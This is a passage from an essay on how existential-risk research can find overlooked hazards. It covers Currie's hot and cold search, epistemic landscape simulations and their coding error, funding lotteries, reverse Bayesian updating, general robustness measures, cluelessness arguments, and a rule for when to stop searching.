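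Cremer describes the paper's reception in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which overlaps with the field. Some reviewers had replied that the community's thinking was already very diverse and that the techno-utopian approach did not exist, or at least did not dominate. One reader of the post accepted the description of the approach but thought that the paper attempted too much, often asserted its case instead of arguing it, and ignored the replies that defenders of the approach had made. The reader also complained that it never discussed how a democratic process could represent future generations. Another reader answered that Cremer and Kemp didn't need to refute the approach to show that a lack of diversity does harm. Several funders of such research wrote that they welcomed this kind of criticism.

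The figures from Jehn and colleagues partly support the charge about membership. By their measures, the three most influential authors are Bostrom, Toby Ord and Ćirković, two of whom are philosophers. But Jehn and colleagues also found that research had spread more evenly across subjects since 2010, and that it touched on economics, climate modelling, agriculture and psychology. The charge therefore fits the field's most influential authors better than the field as a whole.

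Cremer and Kemp's remedy also combines kinds of diversity that solve different problems. People with different values may disagree about which futures would be catastrophic, so they can reveal outcomes that the field has ignored. A citizens' assembly is a good place for that discussion, but it would probably not have noticed that chlorine compounds react on ice, and neither would an international committee of philosophers. In Hong and Page's models, the agents agree on how good any proposed solution is, so the group can adopt the best one as soon as somebody finds it. People who study unprecedented catastrophes often can't tell which proposal is best, so Hong and Page's result may not apply to them.

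### Signs that a team lacks a discipline

One sign that a team is missing expertise is an assumption in its work about another field, like Adamala's about the immune system. To find such assumptions, a team can list each step from the hazard to the harm and name a member who has researched it. Atmospheric scientists studying the end of a spraying programme would be able to name many members for the behaviour of the particles but none for the price of wheat.

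Another sign is a limitation that members mention in paper after paper but never investigate. They may have judged it unimportant, or they may lack the training to deal with it. It is worth asking which, because researchers tend to choose problems they know how to solve.

A team's reference list can reveal a gap that its members haven't noticed. If a report on war and hunger cites strategists throughout but hardly any agricultural research, its authors are probably relying on their own ideas about farming. Bibliographic coupling, which measures shared references, can also help a team find collaborators. A large literature on the same system that shares almost no references with the team's work is a good place to look, although some literatures are separate because they have little to offer each other.

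Finally, a team can show its draft to readers from other fields, one at a time, and ask each what they would have investigated first. If four of the last ten readers named an important variable that was missing, the team should keep inviting people. If none of them did, that is mildly reassuring, provided they came from ten different fields, since ten economists with nothing to add would show only that the team probably has enough input from economics.

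## Organising research so that distant ideas are tried

A team that knows which outsider it needs still has to persuade that person to join, and the outsider may have good reasons to refuse. The work may be hard to fund, end up in a minor journal, and count for little in university hiring. Currie thinks pressures like these make science too cautious to study existential risk well. Currie proposes changing the incentives, because scientists will adapt to whatever incentives they face.

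### Hot and cold search

Currie calls a search hot if it leaps to distant solutions and cold if it works through nearby ones. Currie's terms come from the behaviour of molecules, which jump around erratically when they have plenty of energy and move slowly when they are colder.

How distant a solution is depends on what the searcher expects. Asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, nearly everyone says 9. The answer is 11 if the rule is "1, then the odd primes", and 2 if the numbers are the decimal digits of 359/2645. A cold searcher tries 9, then answers that follow from other familiar rules. A hot searcher might try the fraction early, though usually to no benefit. Currie defines a person's creativity as proportional to how likely they are to attempt solutions distant from their own expectations.

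A group's creativity is proportional to how likely its members are to explore a wide range of solutions between them, so an exploratory group doesn't need bold members. Imagine 100 possible approaches in a row and ten cautious researchers, each of whom checks a starting point and the three approaches on either side of it. If they all start in the same place, they check seven approaches between them. If they start ten places apart, they check 70. Ten bold researchers who each picked seven approaches at random would check only about 52, because they would sometimes repeat one another's work. If they also kept no records, the group would learn very little from what they tried.

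Communication can make a group explore less. Currie describes models in which scientists choose repeatedly between two options without knowing which is better, like gamblers choosing between two slot machines. If everyone sees everyone else's results, an early run of bad luck can lead the whole community to abandon the better option. In Kevin Zollman's version, hiding some results from some scientists can keep the group trying both options for longer. This is a reason to have several teams list hazards separately before comparing their lists.

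A cold search can also cover everything if it goes on for long enough. Investigators of existential risk can't count on having that much time, because a hazard may arrive before a methodical search reaches it.

### Why science favours cold search

Much of Currie's case against the present system comes from *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, by the philosopher Kyle Stanford (2015). Stanford had argued earlier that scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, even alternatives that the evidence of the day supported reasonably well. Critics replied that modern scientific communities should be less prone to this because they are larger and better connected. Stanford thinks they are more prone to it, because of how scientists now earn a living.

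Before the middle of the nineteenth century, most people who did research in Europe and America did not depend on it for their income. Many had private wealth or aristocratic patrons, and few patrons knew enough to dictate a method or a theory. Professional scientists need their colleagues to think well of their work. After the Second World War, governments began to fund academic research through a few central agencies, which asked other scientists to review each proposal. Vannevar Bush had argued for such funding in 1945 by praising "the free play of free intellects", but applicants soon learned to propose what reviewers were likely to approve. The physicist Luis Alvarez said that no group of peers would have approved his 72-inch bubble chamber, a particle detector. Large laboratories also discourage strange ideas, because a leader who pursues one risks the careers of everyone who works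 there.

Currie adds several more obstacles to exploratory research. Funders usually want to know in advance what a project will achieve, which is difficult for researchers who want to explore. Rowland and Molina's grant was originally for work on radioactive tracers, and a stricter funder might have objected when they turned to CFCs. The best-regarded journals publish mainly work central to their own discipline, so work that crosses disciplines tends to appear in lesser ones. Jobs are also scarce. Currie cites a *Nature* editorial which reported that only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students will get a permanent university post, though about three-quarters of the early-career scientists in a large survey wanted a career in research. Someone facing those odds has little reason to choose work that makes a post harder to get. Even showing interest in a disreputable idea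 can damage a scientist's reputation, which the philosopher Huw Price calls a "reputation trap".

There is some experimental evidence that reviewers prefer the familiar. Stanford cites a 1977 study in which referees rated a manuscript's methods and data more highly when its conclusions agreed with their presumed views. In another, from 2000, reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above those of unorthodox ones, although the evidence was equally strong. Carson, Zivin and Shrader (2023) note that critics around the world often accuse science funders of preferring incremental projects to radical ones.

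This evidence supports the claim that reviewers are biased, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that science has become less exploratory overall. There are far more scientists now than in Darwin's day. If there were a thousand times as many, each half as likely to try something strange, they would still do 500 times as much strange work in total. Stanford's history also can't show how many good ideas were missed because most people could not afford to be gentlemen amateurs.

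Reforming the funders would not remove all the caution, either. *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific research* (2019) is about conservatism inherent in research itself. For example, a laboratory that has spent five years perfecting a technique has good reason to look next at whatever the technique can measure, whoever is paying.

### A model of scientists exploring a landscape

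It is hard to experiment on whole scientific communities, so philosophers have simulated them. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, built the landscape model that Currie uses to describe second-order ignorance. It works like this:

1. The landscape is a grid of 101 × 101 squares whose edges wrap round. Each square is one approach to a topic, made up of a question, instruments, a way of analysing the data and background theories.
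2. Most squares have no scientific significance, but two hills of increasingly significant ones rise from this plain.
3. The scientists start at random points on the plain and cannot see the whole map.
4. In each round, every scientist follows a fixed rule for moving.

"Controls" ignore everybody else. They keep going while the ground rises, and step back and turn when it falls. "Followers" look at the eight neighbouring squares and move to a visited one that is higher than their own. If there is none, they try an unvisited one. "Mavericks" prefer unvisited squares as long as the ground is not falling.

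In the original simulations, mavericks did far better than the others. Ten of them nearly always found both peaks, in 80 rounds on average. After 200 rounds, 400 mavericks had visited 90% of the squares on the hills, whereas 400 followers had visited only 17% after 1,000 rounds.

Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of the hills that the group explored from 17% to 28%, and adding ten to 100 followers raised it from 7% to 15%. Weisberg and Muldoon inferred that mavericks explore the hills themselves and also leave trails that help stuck followers to move. They suggested that if mavericks cost more to support, the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks.

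### What went wrong with the model

Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, pointed out that the model didn't really support a mixture, because it implied that everyone should be a maverick. Thoma blamed implausible assumptions and built another landscape model. In that model, dividing labour between explorers and people who develop existing work helps, but only if scientists are flexible enough about changing topic and know enough about work unlike their own. The more flexible and better informed they are, the more they gain from dividing the work.

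Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, then examined the code and found a more basic problem. The program let followers move to a visited square as high as their own, but the published rule required a higher one. A lone follower on the plain would step onto a new square. The only visited square nearby was then the equally low one it had just left, so it went back and spent the rest of the simulation moving between the two. The controls had a different fault, which made them stand still on the plain 98% of the time.

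Alexander and colleagues corrected both rules and ran the comparison again. This table gives the share of groups of ten that found both peaks.

| Rule | Weisberg and Muldoon | Alexander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 100% |
| Followers | 0% | 79% |
| Mavericks | 99% | 75% |

Mavericks no longer did best either, perhaps because the new simulations started scientists in clusters rather than scattering them individually. Controls, who ignore everyone else, did best. In groups of 100, controls explored 74% of the hills within 500 rounds, mavericks 37% and followers 23%.

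The stimulating effect of mavericks on followers disappeared too. On their own, 100 corrected followers explored 23% of the hills in 1,000 rounds. When Alexander and colleagues added 50 mavericks and counted the two types separately, the followers' share fell slightly, to 21%. The group explored more only because the mavericks explored too. In the original version, the mavericks had helped followers explore by offsetting the effect of a programming error.

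Alexander and colleagues also studied a more rugged landscape. They represented a scientist's position as a list of propositions, each believed or not, and let the value of each belief depend on several others, much as a new stain can improve the pictures from one kind of microscope and spoil those from another. In one set of runs with 96 propositions, the value of each depended irregularly on four others. Copying made practically no difference in these runs. Scientists who copied one another's improvements reached an average score of 0.72, and those who worked alone reached 0.70. When the landscape was made smoother, so that similar positions had similar values, copying cut the average number of steps from 998 to 278.

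### What such models can show about real communities

Whether scientists should follow their colleagues depends on the shape of the landscape, and Alexander and colleagues doubt that anyone can know a real landscape's shape. This is awkward for Currie, who says that students of existential risk do not know the shape of theirs. Nobody can tell from a simulation whether a field should have 5% mavericks or 50%, and Weisberg and Muldoon themselves thought it premature to draw quantitative conclusions.

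The models' most serious limitation is that their landscapes have fixed dimensions. A simulated scientist can overlook a peak but can never discover a new dimension, as the ozone researchers did when they began to consider cloud particles. Research also costs nothing in the 2009 model, and a scientist who visits a square always learns its true significance. In practice, it may take decades to establish whether a newly proposed danger to humanity is important, if it can be established at all.

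Mavericks move one square at a time, so they are not hot searchers in Currie's sense. Currie acknowledges this and treats them as another example of cautious individuals who make an exploratory group. The simulations are therefore more relevant to spreading researchers out than to encouraging any of them to make large jumps.

Simple models are still useful for testing general claims. One reasonable model in which sharing results does harm is enough to show that sharing isn't always good. Currie wants to combine simple models with detailed descriptions of particular fields, use them to suggest reforms, and then try the reforms out. That is a sensible use of the models, provided somebody checks their code.

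### Whether distant ideas are a sign of healthy research

Schneider (2020), in *Creativity in the social epistemology of science*, questions Currie's measure itself, using the physicist Carlo Rovelli's complaint that some theoretical physicists propose extra dimensions or new fields and, if challenged, ask "why not?". Rovelli thinks physics advances through new data or through studying what successful theories already imply and where they conflict. Special relativity, for instance, came from working out how mechanics and electromagnetism could both be right.

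A community of "why not?" physicists seems to score highly on Currie's measure, since it proposes ideas far from accepted theory, but if Rovelli is right, such a community is also unhealthy. Schneider concludes that we don't yet understand well how creativity, conservatism and the health of a science are related.

The case is ambiguous because Currie measures distance from the searcher's own expectations. A physicist who has spent twenty years adding dimensions to theories is not going far by adding one more. By that standard, the community may be conducting a cold search among exotic theories, and Rovelli's patient study of old theories might be the distant option. But if the same research counts as hot or cold depending on whose expectations one starts from, a funder can't easily use the measure to decide what to support.

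Currie's example of a science heating up also partly supports Rovelli. For over a century, palaeontologists divided dinosaurs into two main groups by the structure of their hips. In 2017 Baron and colleagues reanalysed a wide range of anatomical features and drew the family tree differently. Critics found only weak support for the old tree, so several arrangements that had been ruled out became worth studying. But Baron's group opened up these possibilities by methodically comparing many bones.

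Currie has a good reply on the main point, however, because he never treats distance as a general measure of health, and he allows that cold search may be best in most fields. He calls a scientific community "well adapted" if its incentives promote the results people want from it, given its epistemic situation. The philosopher Philip Kitcher's older idea of a "well-ordered" science concerns which research to choose, given its costs and people's informed preferences. Currie adds that the cost and effectiveness of research depend partly on incentives that we can change. Fundamental physics has extremely successful theories, and any new proposal must agree with them. The study of existential risk has no comparable theory, so staying close to accepted ideas gives it much less protection against error. An amount of leaping that would be wasteful in physics could therefore be useful here.

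Another worry is that a field with so few constraints will fill up with catastrophes proposed only because nothing rules them out. Currie distinguishes creative search from chaotic search, and says that some inventive people have well-trained expectations about which tricks might work in outlandish situations. But Currie admits that the official definition doesn't obviously capture this difference, and suggests that looking at how people update their expectations might help. On that suggestion, a creative searcher, unlike a chaotic one, uses each failed idea to decide what to try next.

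Another possible repair is to build value into the definition of creativity. Sánchez-Dorado describes creativity in science as worthy novelty, which can mean clarifying a tradition, being fruitful or serving the aims of exploration. This excludes idle speculation, but somebody then has to judge what is worthy. If established experts in the field do the judging, research is again subject to the reviewers' caution that Currie was trying to escape.

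A better test would be whether anyone can check the idea, with its importance left open. Most immunologists were not thinking about anything like mirror life, but they could compare the warning about it with what they knew about how the body detects bacteria. The suggestion that particles in polar clouds helped to destroy ozone was also distant, and expeditions tested it within a year or so. By contrast, nobody would know how to check a proposal that some undiscovered field might one day dissolve the planet. The test could miss a real danger that can't be checked at first, but a reviewer can apply it without knowing which disciplines will matter.

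The philosopher Alexander Bird disagrees with Currie more directly, arguing in *The tension between creativity and truth* that science already values creativity too highly and truth too little. He cites the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed to hold up when others repeated the work. Both could be partly right, since journals may be too fond of surprising results and funders too wary of unfamiliar approaches. For example, a psychologist can please a journal by finding a startling effect with a standard questionnaire and forty students, without trying a new approach. For existential risk, it makes sense to let people investigate a wide range of ideas but hold their conclusions to strict standards.

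### Lotteries, rewards and laboratories

Currie leaves detailed reforms to later work but mentions some that already exist. The US National Science Foundation has grants for exploratory research, and the journal *PLOS ONE* publishes any study that its reviewers consider methodologically sound, whether or not they think it is important. Currie wrote the paper for a special issue, *Creativity, Conservatism & the Social Epistemology of Science*, whose other contributors consider how money, credit and scientists' training affect the balance between creativity and conservatism. They include Shahar Avin on funding lotteries, Remco Heesen on credit for mavericks and Cailin O'Connor on how conservative science spreads.

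Funders that use a lottery usually remove unsound proposals first, then draw the winners at random. New Zealand's Health Research Council has funded its Explorer Grants this way since 2013. Lotteries are attractive because reviewers who merely dislike an unfamiliar idea can't deny it funding by ranking it low.

A lottery may help distant ideas less than enthusiasts hope. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, five of them distant, and can pay for ten. If reviewers always rank the distant ones below the top ten, the funder will support none of them. If 60 proposals, including four distant ones, instead pass an initial check and enter a lottery, each has a one-in-six chance, and the funder will support an average of about two distant proposals every three rounds. The lottery removes a bias against distant ideas but doesn't favour them, and it can't help if hardly anybody submits one. Reviewers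 running the check can also still reject a proposal because it sounds like science fiction, as mirror cells once did to immunologists.

Rewarding mavericks directly would give people a reason to submit such proposals. But scientists might then supply whatever looks unusual, producing more of the physics that Rovelli complains about. Paying only for success avoids this but mainly attracts people who can afford to fail. Currie leaves open whether grand prizes such as the Nobel encourage risk-taking at all. Heesen doubts that adjusting the credit scientists receive is a straightforward way to get the right mix of mavericks and followers, even in theory.

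O'Connor's work suggests that changing what individuals want might not be enough. As Currie summarises it, successful laboratories pass on their methods to new ones, and under some conditions this favours conservative science. Currie thinks it likely that a cautious method is easier to pass on than a talent for picking bold ideas that work. Suppose a cautious laboratory and a bold one are equally successful, and each trains ten students who start their own laboratories. If eight of the cautious students can reproduce their teacher's success but only three of the bold ones can, cautious laboratories will outnumber bold ones by eight to three in the next generation and by about seven to one in the one after. This can happen without anyone being timid or biased. To change the outcome, a funder would need to support bold laboratories for long enough to train successors, which a single two-year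 grant would not do.

Currie also takes O'Connor's model as a warning against assuming that more competition between scientists will make science more conservative. Many critics of modern science assume this, and Currie's own points about scarce jobs seem to suggest it too.

### Methodological omnivores

Currie calls palaeontologists, geologists and archaeologists "methodological omnivores" because they will use almost any method that yields evidence. They build tools and models for the particular case instead of relying on general-purpose ones. They also tell detailed stories about what might have happened. These stories connect hypotheses that would otherwise stay separate, and they often imply something that researchers can look for.

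Someone studying whether civilisation could recover from ten years of failed harvests could take the effects on crops from simulations, the behaviour of governments from historical famines, and the loss of skills from archaeological sites where people stopped making complicated goods. None of these closely matches a worldwide collapse. But if a scenario combining them implied that seed stocks would run out in the second year, an agronomist could check how much seed countries keep.

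This approach is the easiest option to start with because a team can adopt it without waiting for a funder to change its rules. It won't protect the team's younger members when they apply for jobs in departments that want a specialist. Archaeologists who borrow methods can also discover their mistakes more easily than researchers who study an unprecedented catastrophe. Another excavation may contradict the archaeologists, but the catastrophe researchers can only check the steps of their scenario separately.

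### Testing the reforms

A funder that awards grants by lottery can measure the effect of the money by comparing what winners and losers do afterwards, because chance decides which eligible applicants are funded and the two groups should otherwise be similar. Supporters of lotteries could make more use of this. To find out whether a lottery leads to more distant ideas than ordinary review does, the funder would have to assign applicants at random to one system or the other and tell them which before they apply, since part of the hoped-for effect is that people will write bolder proposals.

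Since nobody can count the catastrophes such a trial prevents, researchers could judge it by recording how many projects drew on a discipline new to the funder, how many identified a variable that specialists later added to their models, and how many led nowhere. They should expect many projects to lead nowhere under any system that works, because a funder whose exploratory projects nearly all succeed has probably been choosing safe ones.

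The people in these trials would be taking risks with their careers, and Currie thinks the organisers should provide safety nets. Safety nets would also make the results more informative. If only scientists with permanent posts dare to take part, the organisers will learn little about younger scientists, who have the most to lose from an unusual project under the present system.

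## Making decisions while the list is incomplete

Nobody will be able to certify that the list of hazards is complete, however well funders organise exploratory research. Investigators must therefore give advice before they know all the facts, like the conservation biologists Soulé described. They may have to revise that advice when a new hazard turns up, and how much they revise it depends partly on how the discovery changes their beliefs about the known ones.

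### Adding a new possibility

Ordinary Bayesian updating discards the possibilities that a new fact rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest. It never adds a possibility. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2013), the economists Karni and Vierø propose running the procedure backwards when a new possibility turns up. The new possibility gets some probability, and the probabilities of the old ones shrink by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same.

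Suppose investigators know of two ways in which civilisation might end this century, and have estimated the probability that each will happen first and the probability that neither will happen. They then discover a third way and give it a 4% chance of happening first. That leaves 96% for the old outcomes, so they multiply each old probability by 0.96.

| What ends civilisation this century | Before | After |
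|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.96% |
| An engineered pandemic | 3% | 2.88% |
| The newly discovered hazard | not listed | 4% |
| None of these | 96% | 92.16% |

The pandemic is still three times as likely as the nuclear war. The total risk has nearly doubled, from 4% to 7.84%, although each known hazard now looks slightly less likely.

The rule doesn't determine the 4%. If the investigators had chosen 20%, the old figures would have fallen to 0.8%, 2.4% and 76.8%, and the ratios between them would have been just as correct. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this but point out that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply anyone's starting probabilities either. That is true, but the gap matters more here because people can often base a starting probability for a familiar hazard on accident records, which don't exist for a newly discovered one.

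Karni and Vierø derive their rule from assumptions about how people choose, mainly that a discovery should not change anyone's preference between two actions that differ only in the old possibilities. In their model, a state of the world specifies what every available action would lead to. Two actions (spraying particles into the stratosphere or not) and two consequences (harvests hold up or fail) give 2² = 4 states. If somebody discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9 states, and the probabilities of the original four keep their ratios. If somebody invents a third action instead, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two according to what the new action would do. Each pair's total probability then keeps the same ratio to the other pairs' totals as the old states had to each other.

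The rule also applies when the unknown is a connection between familiar things. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but in effect gave a connection between them a probability of zero. Ordinary updating cannot raise a probability of zero, but Karni and Vierø's rule can, by slightly lowering all the other probabilities in proportion.

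### When the discovery is itself evidence

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that rationality doesn't always require keeping the old ratios, because becoming aware of something can be a reason to favour one old possibility over another. For example, nineteenth-century physicists had never considered special relativity. When Einstein introduced the theory and they came to accept it, they became more confident that the measured speed of light doesn't depend on the observer's speed.

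In another of their examples, a cinema is showing either a thriller or a comedy, and someone thinks the two equally likely. This person then realises for the first time that films differ in how difficult their language is. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the language is probably easy, and the person associates easy language with thrillers. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is an 80% chance that the language is easy, and that 70% of films with easy language and 30% of films with difficult language are thrillers. The chance of a thriller is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. The odds have moved from even to about 1.6 to 1, although the person has learned nothing new about tonight's film.

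The ozone hole illustrates this objection. Before researchers took cloud particles seriously, their models predicted the worst ozone losses near 40 km. Had they added the particles to their list and kept the old ratios, they would still have considered losses at that height more likely than losses lower down, even though the particles were a reason to expect damage lower down and near the poles.

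A defender of the rule could say that in such cases the person first becomes aware of more possibilities, which leaves the ratios intact, and then learns something that changes the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because no new information arrives to cause the change. In response to counterexamples by Anna Mahtani, Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, in which people revise their picture of what is possible and then extend their beliefs to it. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the revision before we can state a rule for the extension.

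In practice, it makes little difference whether investigators count this as one step or two. They can follow Steele and Stefánsson's suggestion to keep the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities when the discovery is irrelevant to the comparison between them. Learning of the danger from mirror life, for instance, is no reason to change how likely an asteroid impact is relative to a super-eruption. But biologists had overlooked a way for an organism to escape the immune system, which is a reason to raise the probability of other engineered diseases relative to both.

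Steele and Stefánsson also doubt whether anyone can make sense of a catch-all, since defining "everything else" seems to require some grasp of everything. Karni and Vierø (2016) are more optimistic. They model people who expect to discover consequences they can't now imagine, and who have beliefs about how likely that is. Investigators can assign a probability to something being missing, but they can't infer from it whether a particular action would make the missing hazards more or less dangerous.

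### Protection that works against many causes

One way around this difficulty is to choose measures that would help whatever the cause. According to *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, the most straightforward implication of taking unknown risks seriously is to spend more on general robustness and less on particular known risks. But Dickens, its author, adds that this might not matter much, because work on known risks seems more tractable and the world already badly neglects those risks.

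An example with invented numbers shows why tractability matters. Suppose the known hazards carry a 4% risk this century, of which pandemics account for 3 percentage points. A budget could either cut the pandemic risk by a tenth or buy general protection that cuts every risk, listed or not, by a fiftieth. The pandemic programme lowers the total risk by 0.3 points. If unlisted hazards carry a risk of 1 in 30 (about 3.3%), as Ord estimated for unforeseen human-made ones, general protection lowers the total by only about 0.15 points. General protection would be the better choice only if the unlisted risk were above 11%. If it cut every risk by a twentieth instead, it would be better even at Ord's figure.

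General measures can fail too. The last column of this table contains dangers that a planner could easily leave out, as stand-ins for those that nobody has listed.

| Measure | Main cost | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored food | Buying, guarding and replacing the stock | A mould that spreads through the stores |
| Spare capacity, such as extra power stations | Paying for equipment that usually stands idle | A flaw in a part that the main and spare systems share |
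| Layered prevention | Building and testing every layer | A single event that disables all the layers |
| Response and recovery plans | Training, tools, seeds and records | A regime that seizes the supplies and keeps power |
| Reversible steps with monitoring | Slower benefits and years of measurement | Harm that shows up only when it is too late to undo |
| Precautionary delay | The benefits lost while waiting | A danger that the delayed technology would have prevented |

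Storing food for the whole world would be expensive. Feeding 8 billion people for a year takes about 1.75 billion tonnes of grain, at roughly 0.6 kg each a day. That much grain would cost around $440 billion at $250 a tonne, excluding storage. A smaller stock could still feed people while farmers change crops or factories start producing food that needs little sunlight. That would help after an eruption or a nuclear war, but much less if the disaster had also wrecked the factories.

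Planners overestimate the reliability of layered safeguards if they assume that the layers fail independently. On that assumption, three safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand. But if an unlisted event disables all three in 1% of cases, the overall chance of failure is about 1.1%, eleven times as high. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would hardly help, because the same event would probably disable it too. It would be better to add one that works differently and belongs to a different organisation.

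Reversible steps are attractive because they let investigators change course when they discover something, but a decision can be reversible even when its effects aren't. A government can withdraw a permit for a chemical in a day, but if the chemical has an atmospheric lifetime of 50 years, as one of the CFCs does, about 37% of it will still be in the air 50 years after emissions stop. Before calling a step reversible, investigators should ask how long its effects last and how soon instruments would detect any harm.

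Delay can also increase risk. Suppose a new technology has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and ten more years of research would halve that chance. Waiting would remove half a percentage point of risk. But if the technology would protect people from a separate catastrophe with a 0.1% chance of happening each year, ten years without it would add about one percentage point. Delay achieves nothing if nobody does the research in the meantime, or if less careful developers go ahead anyway.

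It also matters whether an unknown hazard is already possible. Dickens suggests that thinking harder about sources of risk could uncover dangers that exist today, but would probably not help much with those that depend on technology nobody has invented. To prepare for these, one could hold money in a fund for decades or centuries, until the risk seems high enough to justify spending it. The fund would be useless if the financial system collapsed or the danger arrived too quickly for money to help.

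The essay also reports general measures that Pamlin and Armstrong suggested, including global coordination, better risk assessment, and sensors and surveillance to catch unknown dangers early. But a surveillance system that could detect an unfamiliar pathogen or a secret laboratory anywhere in the world would also be very useful to a permanent dictatorship.

### Whether anyone can compare total consequences

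Even storing food could do harm, because a government that could feed its people through a nuclear winter might be slightly more willing to risk a nuclear war. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes simple and complex doubt about the effects of an action. Chatting to a stranger could change the course of history, but there is no more reason to expect a change for the worse than for the better. Greaves argues that this simple kind of doubt is harmless. Storing food seems to raise the complex kind, in which there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and it is unclear how to weigh them.

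Anthony DiGiovanni extends the problem to effects that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, introduces an expected value that explicitly allows for unawareness, and argues that we can't use it to compare strategies. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument for people who give weight to everyone's welfare, however distant in space or time:

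1. Such a person can justify preferring one action to another on these grounds only if they have reason to expect its total consequences to be better.
2. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason, and any best guess would be arbitrary.
3. Because of unawareness, our understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other.

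The argument allows a range of expected values instead of one number. Suppose that reasonable ways of accounting for unknown effects give a food reserve an expected value anywhere from 20 units of harm to 50 units of good. Taking the midpoint would treat the two ends as equally credible, which the evidence doesn't support. Adding one unit of certain benefit would break a tie, but here it only shifts the range to between 19 units of harm and 51 of good, so it's still unclear whether the reserve does more good than harm.

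DiGiovanni supports the third premise by noting that people trying to improve the far future have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their conclusions. Little constrains guesses about the effects still missing, and the hypotheses that occur to people may be the ones they find interesting. The conclusion does not affect other reasons for action, such as honesty, compassion or, presumably, an official's duty to the people of their own country.

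### Replies to the challenge

DiGiovanni argues that investigators who don't know whether the missing effects are good or bad shouldn't treat them as cancelling out, because discovering one new effect should change their beliefs about the others and upset the balance. This argument isn't convincing by itself. A card player can reasonably treat red and black as equally likely before any cards are face up, even though seeing some of them would change the odds. DiGiovanni makes a better point in the discussion beneath *Cluelessness*, which is that investigators already have evidence about the direction of the missing effects, but it conflicts, and it is unclear which direction it favors overall.

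Another reply, which DiGiovanni attributes to Ngo, is that the argument would also undermine ordinary decisions. People overlook possibilities in those too, and nobody concludes that they have no reason to take an umbrella. DiGiovanni responds that filling in the missing details in other reasonable ways doesn't change the answer about umbrellas, but does change the answer about the whole future. This seems right, but it suggests that many decisions about catastrophes lie in between. Whether a grain reserve would reduce starvation over the next twenty years is much more like an ordinary question than whether it would improve the next billion years.

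According to *A case for ignoring unawareness*, a natural pragmatic response is to act as if the challenge were mistaken, since if it is correct there is no good reason to do anything else. But the essay acknowledges that other reasons for acting would remain and might favour something different. One reader of DiGiovanni's post suspects that the same doubts undermine those reasons too. That is more plausible for compassion, which aims at good effects, than for a rule against lying.

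In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument. It attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges awarded several prizes but withheld the largest, of up to $50,000, because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument withstands the critiques.

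Elliott Thornley's winning essay accepts ranges of expected value and shows that they still rule some actions out. Suppose there are two reasonable ways of allowing for unknown effects, and three actions with these values:

| Action | On the first way | On the second way |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

C is never the best action, and the coin toss beats it either way. This gives us an impartial reason to prefer the coin toss to C, which contradicts the claim that no such reason ever exists. Thornley then recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one reasonable view, such as A. Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, liked the argument but thought this was very weak support for an action, because the same action may look terrible on another view. Clifton also doubted whether we can tell in practice which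 actions meet Thornley's condition.

Magnus Vinding objects that, under the usual rule for ranges, a single dissenting estimate can block a verdict on which all the others agree. He proposes using degrees of preference instead, such as the difference between the midpoints of two ranges divided by the sum of their half-widths. If A ranges from −2 to 10 and B from −3 to 3, the midpoints are 4 and 0 and the half-widths are 6 and 3, so A is ahead by 4/9, or 0.44. This formula still depends on the ends of the ranges, and Clifton's main worry was that these are hopelessly fuzzy. It is also vulnerable to the outliers Vinding complains about. If one more estimate extends A's range down to −20, its midpoint falls to −5, its half-width rises to 15 and the score becomes −0.28, which puts B ahead.

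The other prize-winning essay defends "bracketing", which means basing decisions on the consequences we aren't clueless about. In the essay's version, we consider people one at a time and prefer an action if it is better for somebody and, as far as we can tell, worse for nobody. DiGiovanni, one of the judges, found the reasoning careful but doubted that it would settle many decisions, because an action can look good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

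None of these replies restores a complete ranking of actions by their total consequences. Thornley's does refute the claim that impartial reasons never favour anything, though it may rule out few real policies. The most practical response is for investigators to limit their claims. They can give evidence that a measure would reduce the chance of mass starvation in the next twenty years without claiming to know its net effect on the rest of history. But this narrower claim doesn't address the very long future, which is the main reason many people care about existential risk.

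### When to stop searching

Searching takes money, and people may go unprotected while it continues. Let *q* be the chance that another month of searching changes the recommendation, *G* the average gain if it does, and *c* the cost of the month, including any harm from waiting. The team should continue while

*q* × *G* > *c*

Suppose a better recommendation would be worth $500 million on average and a month costs $4 million. The team can estimate *q* with the Good–Turing method. In the earlier example, with 30 unique mentions out of 120, the next mention had about a 25% chance of being new. If a month of interviews produces four more mentions, and one new hazard in fifty would change the advice, *q* is about 4 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 2%. Another month is then worth about $10 million, which is more than it costs, so the team should carry on. It should stop when *q* falls below 0.8%.

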